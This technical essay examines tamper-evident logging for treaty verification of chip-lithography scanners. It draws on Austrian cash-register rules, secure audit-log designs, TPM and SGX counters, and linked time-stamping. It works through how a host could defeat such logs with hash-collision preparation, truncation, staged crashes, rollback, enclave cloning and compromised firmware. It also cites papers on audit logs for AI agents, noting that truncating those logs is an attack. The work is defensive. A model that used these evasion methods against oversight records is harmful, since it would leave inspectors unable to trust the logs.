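An owner who retires a register on schedule must create a closing receipt for zero euros. fiskaltrust's *Cash Register Integration* describes software in which the register's log then accepts no further signatures. Scanners need a similar closing record. One from each of ASML's 26 decommissioned EUV machines would at least give the machine's final exposure count, but it could not show that nobody had restarted the machine with the signing unit removed.

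### When the signing unit fails

A restaurant can't stop serving while it waits to replace a broken chip card. The regulation first requires the business to use another working register. If it has none, the failed register keeps printing receipts, with the words "safety device failed" in place of the signature in the code and again in plain text for the customer. efsta's sample code, which comes from such an outage, still has a serial number, an encrypted turnover and a link, because the register produces those, not the signing unit.

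After the repair, the register must create a signed collective receipt for zero euros that shows where the outage began and ended. The owner must also report any failure lasting more than 48 hours, generally within a week. If the example scanner's signing unit failed after record 502 and came back after record 504, records 503 and 504 would be unsigned. Record 505 would be a signed zero record that lists them and gives a count of 50,400.

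The Austrian texts don't make entirely clear how the chain continues across a signing outage. The annex defines a stored form for an unsigned receipt, with the failure notice in place of the signature, and the next receipt could link to that. But under the decree, registers must link to the last signed receipt if unsigned ones come between, and it is unclear whether this rule covers receipts from an outage. If it does, no hash protects the contents of those receipts. An exposure log should link through every record, signed or not, so that the first signature after the repair also covers the unsigned records.

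Even then, the host could have written whatever it liked in records 503 and 504 before the repair. The collective receipt documents the outage but cannot prove that the sales recorded during it are accurate. In 48 hours the example scanner would make 5,760 wafer exposures, enough for 72 finished wafers at 80 exposures each, and the host could repeat the failure every month. Restaurants have to keep serving, but a treaty could require a scanner to stop when it cannot obtain a signature. To avoid expensive stoppages, the plant could install a second signing unit that continues the same chain. Austria already allows a register to switch between several registered units.

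### How long the link should be

An eight-byte link has 2^64 possible values, about 18 billion billion. A host would need roughly that many attempts to replace a signed record with another that had the same link. It would need far fewer if it prepared both versions in advance.

Suppose the host makes 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) versions of record 504 with reticle R-17, and as many with R-04, by varying meaningless digits such as the last decimals of the dose. There are 2^64 ways to pair a version from the first set with one from the second. On average, one pair will share the same eight-byte link, and the chance of at least one match is about 63 per cent. A modern graphics card can compute the SHA-256 hashes for both sets in seconds, and the links for one set take up 34 gigabytes.

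A host that could sign both versions would then have two records that fit the same chain. Every later record, including the zero record in the inspector's files, would be consistent with either. The host could wait to see whether the inspector had found other evidence of the wafer before choosing which version to hand over. The cumulative exposure count would not reveal the substitution, since both versions have 100 fields. A separate running count for each reticle would reveal it, because record 505 would already contain the totals for one version.

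This attack is harder in Austria because the link also covers the previous receipt's signature, so each attempt needs a new signature. A chip card that makes ten signatures a second would take 27 years to make the 8.6 billion required. Someone with a copy of the key, or with approved signing software instead of a sealed unit, could make perhaps 30,000 a second on one processor core and finish in about three days. Even that is a lot of effort to hide the sale of a few meals. The link is presumably only eight bytes long to keep the printed code small.

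A treaty's exposure log has no such constraint, and its attacker may be a state, so it should keep all 32 bytes of the SHA-256 hash. The extra 24 bytes per record would add about 25 megabytes a year on the example scanner. Finding a matching pair would then take about 2^128 hashes. With 16 bytes it would take about 2^64, which the world's bitcoin miners together compute in a fraction of a second. Their chips could not simply switch to this task, but the comparison shows that the computation is feasible.

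It should also be possible to change the log's algorithms, because a treaty might last through several such changes. Each Austrian receipt starts with a short code that identifies the signature method, the hash function and the length of the link. When the authorities no longer consider one of the algorithms secure, they have to define a new code.

### Training sales and test wafers

Registers need a practice mode for new staff. If practice sales left no trace, a shopkeeper could hide real sales by ringing them up as practice. The regulation therefore requires the register to number, sign and log every training entry, and to mark the receipt as a training booking. A paying customer who received such a receipt might question it.

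Scanners have a similar mode. After a repair, engineers expose test wafers to check focus, dose and alignment, using the same light and moving parts as in production. A supposed test can therefore print a good product wafer. The signing unit should sign a record of each test and service exposure, with a label for its purpose.

The Austrian rule leaves training entries out of the running turnover, which is too lenient for a scanner because nobody is present to notice a false label on a wafer, as a diner might notice one on a receipt. If the host labelled 100 of a day's 2,880 wafers as tests, a count that excluded them would be 10,000 fields short, at 100 fields per wafer. The cumulative exposure count should include every field, whatever its label.

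The register also logs and signs a cancelled sale as a negative amount, so the running turnover can fall for honest reasons. An exposure log should instead count every exposure, because a plant that strips a misprinted wafer and exposes it again has used the scanner twice. The count should then never go down, and an inspector can treat any drop as a sign of tampering or a fault.

The regulation bans any feature that bypasses the signing device. But the decree allows registers to leave receipts unsigned when they involve no cash sale or when the register is used abroad, and it permits a switch between country modes. A similar switch on a scanner would create an unlogged mode that the rules allow. A waiter can also take cash without entering the sale, and no register setting prevents this. Lorry tachographs have the same gap.

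## Computer audit logs: cut-off endings and stolen keys

Computers keep audit logs of events such as logins and file changes, and intruders often edit them to hide a break-in. Intruders usually most want to remove the newest entries, and a hash chain alone does not reveal that these are missing. The beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, as Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson point out in *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes software for screening genome-editing plans.

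Suppose the host deletes the example scanner's last two records, 504 and 505, and hands over the rest. The signature on record 503 is valid, and its hash, number and count follow correctly from record 502. These checks do not detect the deletion because a record cannot contain the hash of a later one, which did not yet exist when the record was written. They would also fail to detect the deletion of the last hour's 120 records.

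If the log continues, though, the next record will expose the truncation. The signing unit still holds the latest number and hash, so it will number that record 506 and include *h*(505) in it. Truncation works best when the log has ended, or when the host can break the signing unit or restore it to an earlier state. It can also fool an inspector who reads a file sent from the plant without requesting a new record from the unit.

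### Replacing the key after every record

Anyone who steals the signing key can rewrite the log as well as shorten it. Forward security limits the damage by changing the key often, so that a stolen key can't be used to forge older records. According to Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee were the first to define this property for audit logs. Their *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001) began as a 1998 draft. Their log changes its key at the end of each period and adds an entry with the number of entries in that period.

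Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, change the key after every entry. Like the early seismic stations, their design uses shared-key tags, or message authentication codes (MACs). If *K*(*n*) is the key for record *n*, the signing unit computes

tag(*n*) = MAC(*K*(*n*), *h*(*n*))

*K*(*n* + 1) = *H*(*K*(*n*))

It then erases *K*(*n*). The inspector has a copy of the first key, *K*(1), and can hash it repeatedly to get all the others. Computing a year of keys for the example scanner would take about a million hashes, which a laptop can do in around a second.

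Suppose the host opens the unit just after the unit has finished record 505. The host finds *K*(506), but to change the reticle in record 504 it needs *K*(504), which it could get only by reversing the hash function twice. It can easily compute *K*(507) and every later key, so it can forge any record from 506 onwards. Schneier and Kelsey accept this limit, since a machine under an attacker's control will write whatever the attacker wants. If the theft happens after the unit computes a tag but before it erases the key, the current record is unprotected too.

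The inspector has to check every tag, not just the last one. Ma and Tsudik describe an attack that is possible otherwise. The host steals *K*(506), changes the reticle in record 504 and recomputes the hashes of 504 and 505, but leaves their old tags in place. It then writes record 506 with a valid tag. An inspector who checks only the hash chain and the tag on 506 finds nothing wrong, although the tags on 504 and 505 no longer match.

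All of this fails if the host ever had *K*(1), because it could then compute every key and rewrite the whole log. The unit should therefore generate the key internally and send it out encrypted for the inspector. Erasure must also work, because flash memory often keeps old data after the software has replaced it. A host that copied the unit's memory on the first day could also rewrite the log.

The inspector also has *K*(1), so he could forge records, as with any shared key. Digital signatures avoid this. For example, the unit could make a new key pair every day, sign the new public key with the old private key, and then erase the old private key. The inspector would need only the first public key to check the records. Someone who stole the private key on the tenth day could rewrite that day's records but not those from the first nine days.

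Schneier and Kelsey mostly assume a machine that can be trusted until somebody breaks into it, but a scanner's host may intend to cheat from the start. Their closest example to a scanner is an electronic wallet, a sealed device held by a customer who might profit from tampering. They expect the seal to stop most attackers, and want the log to survive if one gets through. Forward security would protect a scanner's log in the same way. If the host needed 90 days to open the signing unit, it could not rewrite the 259,200 records made in that time, though it could still delete the most recent ones.

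Forward security is already available for ordinary servers, for instance in the *secure-logging* module of syslog-ng, a program that collects system logs.

### One tag for the whole log

Ma and Tsudik call the deletion of the newest entries a truncation attack. They found that the designs of Bellare and Yee, Schneier and Kelsey, and a later public-key version by Holt were all vulnerable to it. A trusted server could notice the missing entries if the machine wrote them at a fixed rate, but most computers log events only as they happen. A scanner could keep to a fixed rate more easily by sending "no exposures" messages while idle. A truncated log would then show a period with no messages, which the host would have to explain.

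Ma and Tsudik's own remedy is to replace the separate tags with a single running one, called an aggregate:

*T*(*n*) = *H*(*T*(*n* − 1), MAC(*K*(*n*), record *n*))

The unit keeps only the latest value, which after record 505 is *T*(505), and erases the previous value, the key and the individual MAC. To pass off a log that ends at record 503 as complete, the host needs *T*(503), which it can't work out from *T*(505) or recompute without the old keys.

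They also tested three versions that use signatures, so that anyone can check the log. On a laptop with a 1.73-gigahertz processor, the slowest took 30 milliseconds to sign each entry and 331 seconds to check 10,000 of them. The fastest took 5.6 milliseconds to sign an entry and 21 seconds to check 10,000. Hartung later broke the two faster versions in *Attacks on Secure Logging Schemes* (2017) and found errors in their security proofs. The slowest version would be quick enough for a scanner that writes a record every 30 seconds, and the same laptop would take under ten hours to check a year's log.

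An aggregate has two drawbacks. A failed check shows that somebody changed the log but not where, and the host must never be able to read an old aggregate. If the host could read and save *T*(503) at 04:11:30, it could later submit only the first 503 records with a matching tag. The host would have this opportunity because it is present throughout, unlike an intruder who arrives later.

### What Nitro adds

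Nitro, a logging system for Linux servers described in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025), addresses both drawbacks. It keeps an aggregate in memory and occasionally saves an encrypted copy to disk. An auditor can use the copies to find the last point at which the log was intact. Because an intruder cannot decrypt them, they cannot be used to replace the current tag. KennyLoggings, an earlier system, stored its tags unencrypted, so an attacker could cut the log at any entry and reuse the tag saved there.

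Nitro also signs each entry as soon as the event happens. Hoang, Wu and Yuan report in *Faster Yet Safer* that one earlier attack had broken every other secure logging system except KennyLoggings. The attack alters entries while they wait in a queue for processing. A scanner has a similar gap between exposing a wafer and signing its record. If the data wait in an ordinary computer, that computer can change them before any cryptography protects them.

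Zhao and colleagues tested Nitro on virtual machines with 36 logical processor cores. Under heavy load, Nitro lost 0 to 2.2 per cent of the log data, while QuickLog2, the best earlier system of this type, lost 31 to 98 per cent. QuickLog2 added 16 to 895 per cent to the processor time of the programs it monitored. Nitro added 10 to 25 times less in the stress tests and 2 to 10 times less with everyday software. Nitro used about 345 megabytes of memory, plus up to 65 megabytes in the operating system's kernel. In 20 trials, the team cut a log of 25 attack-related events at random points, and Nitro detected the tampering and recovered the intact entries every time.

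The example scanner would never need that speed. Nitro also assumes that the attacker can't read the kernel's memory until the break-in is complete. A host that administers the scanner's computer could read that memory from the first day, so the keys and the aggregate would have to be inside the sealed signing unit.

### Blaming a power failure

Schneier and Kelsey's logs end with a closing record, after which the machine erases its key. Somebody who cuts the log short can't produce a valid closing record at the new end, so the log appears to have stopped unexpectedly. The host could blame this on a power failure, since it controls the power supply.

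Blass and Noubir introduced this crash attack in *Secure Logging with Crash Tolerance* (2017). A real crash destroys entries that the computer has not yet written to disk and can also destroy keys and tags that it was updating, so an auditor has to tolerate some damage. The attacker deletes the incriminating entries, damages the keys and tags as a real crash would, and crashes the machine. For example, the host could remove records 504 and 505, corrupt the latest tag, cut the power at 04:12:30 and report an electrical fault.

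Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li (2019) explain in *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* that Blass and Noubir's defence encrypts the entries and stores them in random order, so that an intruder can't tell which are the newest. An attacker who sees the disk after every entry, as a scanner's host could, can get round this by saving a copy and restoring it later.

Avizheh and colleagues add a key that changes at random, on average once every *m* records, and keep it in protected memory with another key that changes with every record. If the host shortens the log by too much, the slower key will probably have changed since the new last record and won't match it. If the host deletes both keys, the auditor rejects the log, because a real crash rarely destroys both.

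Suppose that a genuine crash can lose only one record and that *m* is 10. A host that removes ℓ more records than a crash could explain escapes detection with probability at most 0.9^ℓ. It could remove records 504 and 505 undetected up to 90 per cent of the time and 20 records up to 14 per cent of the time, but an hour's 120 records at most about once in 280,000 attempts. With a smaller *m*, shorter cuts are more likely to be detected, but a genuine crash is more likely to destroy both keys. The method also works only if the host cannot copy the protected memory and restore it later.

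A scanner could wait until each record is safely on disk before it exposes the next wafer, which would leave the host with fewer excuses for missing records. Zhou's *CATP* (2026) applies this rule to AI coding agents, which get permission to act only after the system has stored a record of the decision. The full check took about 85 milliseconds, which would slow the example scanner by less than 0.3 per cent. With this rule, a power cut could explain the loss of one record, but to explain the loss of 20, the host would have to claim that the disk had failed.

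Even then, storing the records differently might make some of them recoverable. Blass and Noubir's *Forward Integrity and Crash Recovery for Secure Logs* (2019) spreads each entry over several cells of a table, five in their main example, so that the auditor can rebuild entries after a limited number of cells are lost or altered. The table takes up 12 per cent more space than the plain log. It tolerates the loss of roughly the square root of the total number of entries, or about 1,000 records in a year of the scanner's log. This method also fails if the host destroys the whole disk.

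### Depositing checkpoints

The simplest remedy is to keep some evidence where the host can't reach it. At regular intervals, the signing unit sends an outside party a checkpoint, which is a signed statement of the latest log head and the number of records. A checkpoint sent at 04:20 contains *h*(520) and the number 520. The inspector later compares these with the log, as he would with a zero record from an earlier visit. A log that ends at record 503 is too short, and one with a rewritten record 503 gives a different hash. The inspector needs the records up to 520 for this comparison, whereas web certificate logs use short proofs.

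A checkpoint does not protect entries added after it. Zhou showed this with a log of 600 entries and a checkpoint at entry 400. The checkpoint revealed when the log had been cut to 350 entries, but not when it had been cut to 550. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) proves a similar result for the logs of AI agents, where the interval between checkpoints limits how much an attacker can remove.

For the example scanner, the number of exposed records is 120 times the interval in hours. This table's last column again assumes 80 exposures per finished wafer.

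| Interval between checkpoints | Exposed records | Exposed fields | Equivalent finished wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20 | 2,000 | 0.25 |
| 1 hour | 120 | 12,000 | 1.5 |
| 1 day | 2,880 | 288,000 | 36 |
| 1 week | 20,160 | 2,016,000 | 252 |
| 90 days | 259,200 | 25,920,000 | 3,240 |

These figures assume that every checkpoint arrives on time. As Zhou notes, the exposed period starts at the last checkpoint that the outside party received and kept. An agreement that allowed 48-hour connection failures would in effect have a 48-hour checkpoint interval, even if the official interval were shorter.

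Schneier and Kelsey describe the frequency of contact as a setting that a designer adjusts to the likelihood of break-ins. A treaty would do better to base it on how many wafers the parties can tolerate losing track of. If the host blamed one breakdown a month for missing records, ten-minute checkpoints would let it hide at most 240 wafer exposures a year, enough for three finished wafers. Weekly checkpoints would let it hide up to 241,920 exposures, enough for 3,024 finished wafers.

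Checkpoints take up little storage. *Accountability of Things* (Koisser and Sadeghi, 2023) describes a system in which devices send the hash of every log entry to an outside notary, which could be the manufacturer or a regulator. The notary stores about eight kilobytes per device per hour, or 70 megabytes a year. A notary that sided with the host could discard a checkpoint, so the scanner should send copies to at least two parties who are unlikely to collude. An outside service could also time-stamp each checkpoint.

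States that can't agree on a notary could use a public blockchain, a shared ledger with copies on many computers. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) puts the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 log entries, with one deposit for every 100 entries. At that price per deposit, ten-minute checkpoints for the example scanner would cost about $120 a year. Schneier and Kelsey suggest separate machines could also record each other's log heads. This would achieve little among scanners in the same plant, since one host controls them all, but it could work between plants in rival states.

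A plant that refuses any network connection could send its checkpoints by phone. Schneier and Kelsey propose registering a new log by reading out about 22 digits, 20 of them from a shortened hash. This hash is only slightly longer than the eight-byte link in Austrian receipts, so a host could similarly prepare two versions of a record with the same hash. A full SHA-256 hash has 78 digits and would take about a minute to read aloud. If the plant preferred not to reveal how many wafers it had exposed, it could deposit the hash without the number, and the inspector would look for that hash when he received the full log.

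None of these arrangements helps if the host can restore the signing unit to an earlier state. The host could run the scanner for a week, return the unit to its state at the last checkpoint, sign a few harmless records and deposit the next checkpoint on time. The outside party would hold nothing that contradicted the new log, and the host could repeat this every week. With ten-minute checkpoints, the host would have to restore the unit up to 52,560 times a year, which is harder but could be automated. To prevent this altogether, the unit needs a hardware counter that can only count up.

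## Trusted chips: counters that cannot go back

Rollback means restoring a device or its storage to an earlier state so that later events disappear. Suppose the example scanner starts a log at midnight on Monday. At the end of that day, the host copies the signing unit's storage, which contains the latest record number (2,880), the exposure count and the hash of record 2,880. The scanner runs until the end of Friday and reaches record 14,400. The host then restores Monday's copy and deletes the later records. The unit numbers Saturday's first record 2,881 and links it to record 2,880, so the chain is unbroken and every signature is valid. The log shows the scanner as idle for the four days in which it made 11,520 wafer exposures, enough for 144 finished wafers at 80 exposures each.

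Truncation alone would have left the unit's own copy of the number at 14,400, but rollback changes that too.

Many secure chips have little permanent memory and save their data, encrypted, on the host's disk. Encryption prevents the host from reading or editing the data, but the host could replace Friday's copy with Monday's and the chip would accept it as genuine. A counter kept in the same storage would return to 2,880 along with the rest of the data. *CRISP* (2024), which describes a way to protect the files of cloud programs, points out this weakness in two earlier systems that kept their integrity data in the ordinary file system.

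The unit therefore needs one number that the host cannot restore to an earlier value. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) describes a remedy that uses a monotonic hardware counter, which can go up but never down. A program raises the counter each time it saves its data, and stores the new value with the data. After a restart, it compares the stored value with the counter. Monday's copy contains 2,880 but the counter stands at 14,400, so the unit refuses to continue.

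### What a TPM counts

Most modern PCs have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that holds private keys and signs data with them. The draft *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (2025), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the standard, requires at least six monotonic counters per chip. Software can delete a counter and create another, but the new one must start from the highest value in use. If the host deleted a counter that stood at 14,400, the replacement could not start at 2,880.

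The chip also keeps a clock and counts its interruptions (Trusted Computing Group, *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1*, 2019). Software can set the clock forward but not back. Only installing a new owner resets the clock to zero, and doing so also makes a signing key that cannot leave the chip unusable. The inspector would notice because later signatures would need a different public key to verify them.

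The clock can still repeat times after a power cut. To limit wear, the chip may save the time to permanent memory as rarely as every 70 minutes. If the power fails just before a save, the clock restarts up to 70 minutes behind, enough time for the example scanner to make 140 records. A flag called Safe stays off until the clock has passed the point where times could repeat. A host that cut the power before every save could keep the clock in the same 70 minutes indefinitely. Anyone with the owner's password could also make the clock run about a third too fast or push it years ahead. The clock is therefore poor evidence of the date, though it helps to put records in order.

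The counter resetCount rises each time the chip starts afresh, such as after a full power-off, and restartCount rises when the chip resumes after a suspension. The chip includes the clock, the Safe flag and both counts in the attestations it signs. If the signing unit wrote a record at every start-up, a log that jumped from resetCount 12 to 14 would be missing everything recorded between the start numbered 13 and the next. For privacy, the chip adds a fixed secret number to the counts when it signs with certain keys, but the inspector can still see how much the counts changed.

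The TPM can also keep a running hash of selected commands, while untrusted software stores the full list. A separate counter rises when a new list begins. Sudden power loss erases the running hash but leaves the counter, so a host that cut the power could destroy the evidence of what the commands were, but the counter would still show that the list had existed.

### Binding each record to one counter step

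An ordinary TPM raises a counter with one command and signs its value with another. Unless something links the two commands, the host could have the chip sign two different records, each with the counter value 504. According to Levin's (2009) talk on *TrInc*, the chip has the necessary parts but "lacks the right interface".

The design by Levin, Douceur and colleagues (2009), in *TrInc*, combines the two steps. Its small device receives the hash of a record and the counter value that the record should have. If that value is lower than the current one, the device refuses. Otherwise it signs

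(device identity, counter identity, old value, new value, record hash)

and moves the counter to the new value. For record 504, the old value is 503 and the new one is 504. The device will never bind another record to 504, because the counter has already passed that step.

After Friday's rollback, the scanner's software would request the value 2,881, but the device, still at 14,400, would reject it. The next record would have to use at least 14,401, and its signature would show 14,400 as the old value. An inspector who found this record directly after record 2,880 would know that 11,520 numbers were missing.

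The inspector can also use the old value to check whether a missing number ever belonged to a record. If the log goes from a signature for 502→503 to one for 504→505, the device must have signed something as 504, and the host has withheld it. If the second signature is for 503→505, the device skipped 504 and no record can ever have that number. Because the counter can jump, it could also follow the cumulative exposure count. Record 504 would then move it from 50,300 to 50,400, and the signature would show that the wafer had 100 fields.

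Advancing the counter with each signature prevents two signatures for one counter value, but a signer can still hide earlier data if the signed contents are poorly chosen. Levin and colleagues show this with BitTorrent, where users exchange pieces of files. A user who receives piece *a* signs a list containing only *a*. After receiving *b* and *c*, he signs a two-piece list of *b* and *c*, which hides *a* without reusing a counter value. A scanner that signed only a total and its latest lots could leave out an earlier lot in much the same way. Including the previous record's hash in each record prevents this.

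Levin and colleagues identify four ways their guarantee can fail: the counter goes down, somebody breaks the cryptography, two counters share an identity, or two devices share one. To rule out duplicate counters, each device has a master counter that numbers every counter it creates and never reuses a number. They also prove that a device that signs *n* messages needs at least log₂ *n* bits of memory, because with fewer it would return to an earlier state and could sign a second message from there. The example scanner would make about 21 million records in 20 years, so 25 bits would be enough.

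### When the power fails halfway

Signing a record involves two writes, one to the counter and one to the log, and the power can fail between them. If the unit raises the counter to 504 first, a power failure may leave the log with no record 504, which looks like a deletion. If the unit writes the signed record first, the counter may still be at 503 after the restart. The unit could then sign a different record 504, and the host could discard the original. Raising the counter first is safer because the inspector can see the gap.

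TrInc avoids both problems with a short queue inside the device that holds its latest signatures, perhaps ten. The device adds a signature to the queue before it raises the counter. At start-up, before accepting any request, it deletes queued signatures for values that the counter has not reached. The scanner could use the same method, provided that the unit first saved the record itself:

| Last step before the power fails | Counter | After the restart |
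|---|---|---|
| The unit saves record 504, unsigned | 503 | The unit signs the saved record |
| The unit adds the signature to its queue | 503 | The unit deletes the signature and signs the saved record again |
| The unit raises the counter | 504 | The scanner's computer collects the signature from the queue |
| The scanner's computer saves the signed record | 504 | Nothing is missing |

The unsigned copy has to be inside the sealed unit, where the host cannot alter it.

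The table also assumes that the unit saved some record of the exposure. If the power fails after the scanner exposes a wafer but before the unit receives the data, the log has no trace of the wafer and no missing number. The unit should therefore reserve number 504 before the exposure begins and complete the record afterwards, so that if the data is lost in between, the log has a gap.

An agreement would have to allow a few such gaps, but each should coincide with a rise in resetCount, because the same power cut would have restarted the chip. A host would have to cut the power 80 times to hide one finished wafer.

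### Counters for enclaves

A scanner's maker might prefer to run the signing software on the machine's existing computer. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an area of memory that even the operating system can't read or change. Intel's version is called SGX. But as Chockler and Gotsman explain, an enclave protects a program only while it runs. Once the power is off, someone can replace the program's stored data with an older version without being detected.

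Intel offered a counter service for SGX, but Matetic and colleagues found that raising a counter took 80 to 250 milliseconds and that the memory became unusable after about 1.05 million writes. They also found that reinstalling Intel's software or removing the battery that backs up the computer's start-up settings deleted every counter, and a scanner's host could easily do either.

Their own system, ROTE, has a group of machines store one another's counters. An enclave sends each new value to the group before it accepts the new data, and asks the group for the latest value after a restart. To tolerate *f* compromised machines and *u* unavailable ones, the group needs

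*n* = *f* + 2*u* + 1

members, of which *f* + *u* + 1 must answer. With one of each, the group has four machines and three must answer. Any two sets of three have at least two machines in common. At most one of those is compromised, so an honest machine with the latest value always takes part.

Four scanners in one plant could protect one another this way without an outside connection. An update took 1 to 2 milliseconds on a local network. According to Matetic and colleagues, an attacker can defeat the system only by resetting every machine to its initial state. A host that owned all four scanners could do that, but their logs would start again from zero, and an inspector with any earlier record would notice.

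A program's users can also detect rollback themselves. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) describes a system in which users jointly track the program's history, and a change counts as stable once enough of them, typically a majority, have acknowledged it. This still works if the program moves to another machine, whereas a hardware counter stays behind. Inspectors from several states could do much the same with checkpoints.

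Hardware counters for enclaves have since become harder to find. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026) report in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* that SGX has none in the cloud and that Intel has dropped SGX from its latest desktop processors. They also studied cloning, in which an attacker starts two copies of the same program on one machine. Both copies can access the same stored keys, and SGX cannot tell them apart. Of 72 applications, 14 were vulnerable, including three that used a monotonic counter to prevent rollback.

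If a scanner's signing program checked its counter only at start-up, the host could start two copies from the same data. One would sign records of the real exposures, and the other would produce a harmless log for the inspector. Binding every record to a counter step would expose this. Both copies would take numbers from the same counter, so each log would have gaps where the other copy had signed.

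One application in the study, Proof of Luck, reserves all the machine's counters when it starts, so no second copy can run. Briongos and colleagues also built CloneBuster, which looks for a second copy competing for the processor's cache. It scored up to 0.99 on a combined measure of missed copies and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. For a scanner, a separate chip that runs one fixed program would be simpler than either.

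### Speed and wear

Trusted chips are fast enough to sign the log. The smart card that Levin and colleagues tested took 230 milliseconds to sign a message and raise its counter. Even if the example scanner paused for every signature, it would lose less than 0.8 per cent of its output.

Wear is a more serious problem. At 2,880 records a day, a counter limited to 1.05 million writes would last 365 days. An immersion scanner that handles 330 wafers an hour would reach that limit in 133 days. If the counter had to step once for every field, as a TPM's would, it would wear out on the example scanner in under four days.

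Newer chips may last longer, but the Trusted Computing Group's draft notes that the TPM specification sets no required lifetime for this memory. An agreement would have to set one, and 20 years of records would need about 21 million writes. The unit could make the counter last ten times as long by raising it once every ten records and signing the log head, but the host could then roll the log back by up to nine records without leaving a gap in the counter values.

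The draft also requires two of the six counters to support a mode that writes to permanent memory less often. After a sudden power cut, the chip moves such a counter forward to a value that it cannot have used before. This prevents repeated values but leaves gaps even when no one has removed a record. If the chip saved every hundredth value, nearly 100 missing records could pass as the result of one power cut.

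Levin and colleagues suggest battery-backed memory for their fastest version. This would avoid the wear of flash memory, but the battery would have to be inside the sealed unit. If the battery ran out, the unit should lose its private key along with the counter, so it could not start signing again from zero.

### Replacing a counter

A worn-out counter gives the host a reason to ask for a new one, which could become another way to erase earlier records. The host might even wear the counter out deliberately, since 1.05 million writes at 250 milliseconds each take only three days. The signing unit should therefore raise the counter only when it signs a record, and refuse commands from other software to raise it.

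The chip should be replaced while it still works, for instance at 90 per cent of its write limit, which the example scanner would reach after 328 days. With an inspector present, the old chip would sign a final record containing the new chip's public key. The new chip's first record would contain the hash of that final record and continue the record number and exposure count. The old chip would then erase its private key so that the host could not keep the chip and use it to sign a second log.

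A chip that fails without warning cannot sign a final record. The inspector would have to start the replacement chip from the last record he could verify, and treat any later exposures as unconfirmed. Frequent checkpoints would keep the number of unconfirmed exposures small.

### Attacks on the chip itself

All these guarantees assume that the chip follows its rules. The Trusted Computing Group's analysis of the TPM clock expressly assumes no physical attack. *EmLog* (Shepherd, Akram and Markantonakis, 2017) describes a logger for small devices that runs in a protected part of the processor and handles 430 to 625 entries a second, so it could process the example scanner's daily records in under seven seconds. But the paper also excludes hardware attacks, and a scanner's host would have months alone with the device and perhaps help from a state laboratory.

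If the host could lower the counter without learning the private key, rollback would work again. If it extracted the key, it could also forge records with any counter value. The log would not reveal the break-in, though seals and regular hardware inspections might.

Firmware, the software built into the chip, creates a similar risk. The Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) describes a simplified model in which a small start-up program in the TPM checks the main firmware before running it. The chip can then prove to outsiders which version it runs. This helps an inspector reject an old version with a known fault, but not a new, manufacturer-approved version with a hidden one. A manufacturer under pressure from the host's government could issue firmware that lowers the counter on command.

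An agreement could require two chips from manufacturers in rival states to sign every record, as with Simmons's chain of signing devices. The host would then have to defeat both chips, and even if it succeeded, checkpoints would protect the earlier records.

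## Time-stamping services: when a record was made

A counter puts records in order but doesn't date them. Suppose the limit on reticle R-17 takes effect at midnight, and the example scanner's clock has run six hours slow since the log began. In the first six hours of the limit, the scanner can expose 720 wafers with R-17, and every record will carry the previous day's date. The record numbers, hashes and counts will still be correct. A TPM's clock wouldn't prove when a record was made, since it can repeat times after a power cut.

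An outside party could supply the date, but the inspector would then have to trust that party. Haber and Stornetta (1991) asked in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* how to date a document without trusting whoever supplies the date.

### Linked time-stamps

Haber and Stornetta first considered a service that keeps a dated copy of every document it receives. Such a service can read confidential documents, needs a lot of storage and can't confirm a document's date if it loses the copy. Sending a hash instead of the document solves the first two problems. If the service adds the time to the hash, signs the result and returns it to the client, it doesn't need to keep a copy. But a service that colludes with a client can still sign a false date.

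To prevent this, Haber and Stornetta link each certificate to earlier ones. Certificate *n* is

*C*(*n*) = (*n*, *t*(*n*), *id*(*n*), *y*(*n*), *L*(*n*))

where *t* is the time, *id* identifies the client and *y* is the hash that the client sent. The last item is the link:

*L*(*n*) = (*t*(*n* − 1), *id*(*n* − 1), *y*(*n* − 1), *H*(*L*(*n* − 1)))

The service signs the certificate. After processing the next request, it also tells the client who made that request.

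Suppose scanners in several states send their log heads to one service. The example scanner's request at 04:20 is number 7,001, and number 7,002 comes from a plant in a rival state. The rival's certificate therefore contains the example scanner's hash. If the host later rewrites its log and persuades the service to date the new log head 04:20, the new hash will not match the one in the rival's certificate. The service also cannot give a log head a future date, because the certificate would have to contain hashes from requests the service has not yet received.

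The host and the service could still invent a whole chain of certificates and clients, but according to Haber and Stornetta it would have to be long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. An inspector could stop checking at the first certificate held by a plant he trusted. This check works only if clients keep their certificates. In a second version, each certificate therefore includes data from the previous *k* requests, so that several clients hold the evidence. The service also needs a steady flow of requests, because linking shows only that each request came between its neighbours. Ten scanners that each sent a log head every ten minutes would supply one request a minute on average.

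Another of their schemes has no central service. A public formula turns the document's hash into a list of *k* witnesses, and each of them signs the hash and the time. A client who wants a false date has to keep changing the document until all *k* witnesses are corrupt. If a tenth of the possible witnesses are corrupt and *k* is 20, this takes 10^20 attempts on average. One graphics card testing 10 billion hashes a second would take about 300 years, but a state with 1,000 cards would need less than four months. With 30 witnesses, the average rises to 10^30 attempts.

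Publication also makes collusion harder. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, proposed combining many clients' hashes into a single value and printing it in a newspaper. Libraries would keep the newspaper on microfilm, and nobody could alter every copy. In a message that May (1994) reposted in *coming soon*, Haber said that he and his colleagues had printed a value every week for more than two years among the public notices in the Sunday *New York Times*. Bellcore had also spun off Surety Technologies to sell time-stamping, and the new company planned to produce a combined value more than once a minute.

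Parties to a treaty could print log heads in their official gazettes. A weekly notice would give the host up to a week to choose between versions of its log, so it would work better as a backup to more frequent time-stamps.

### What a time-stamp token contains

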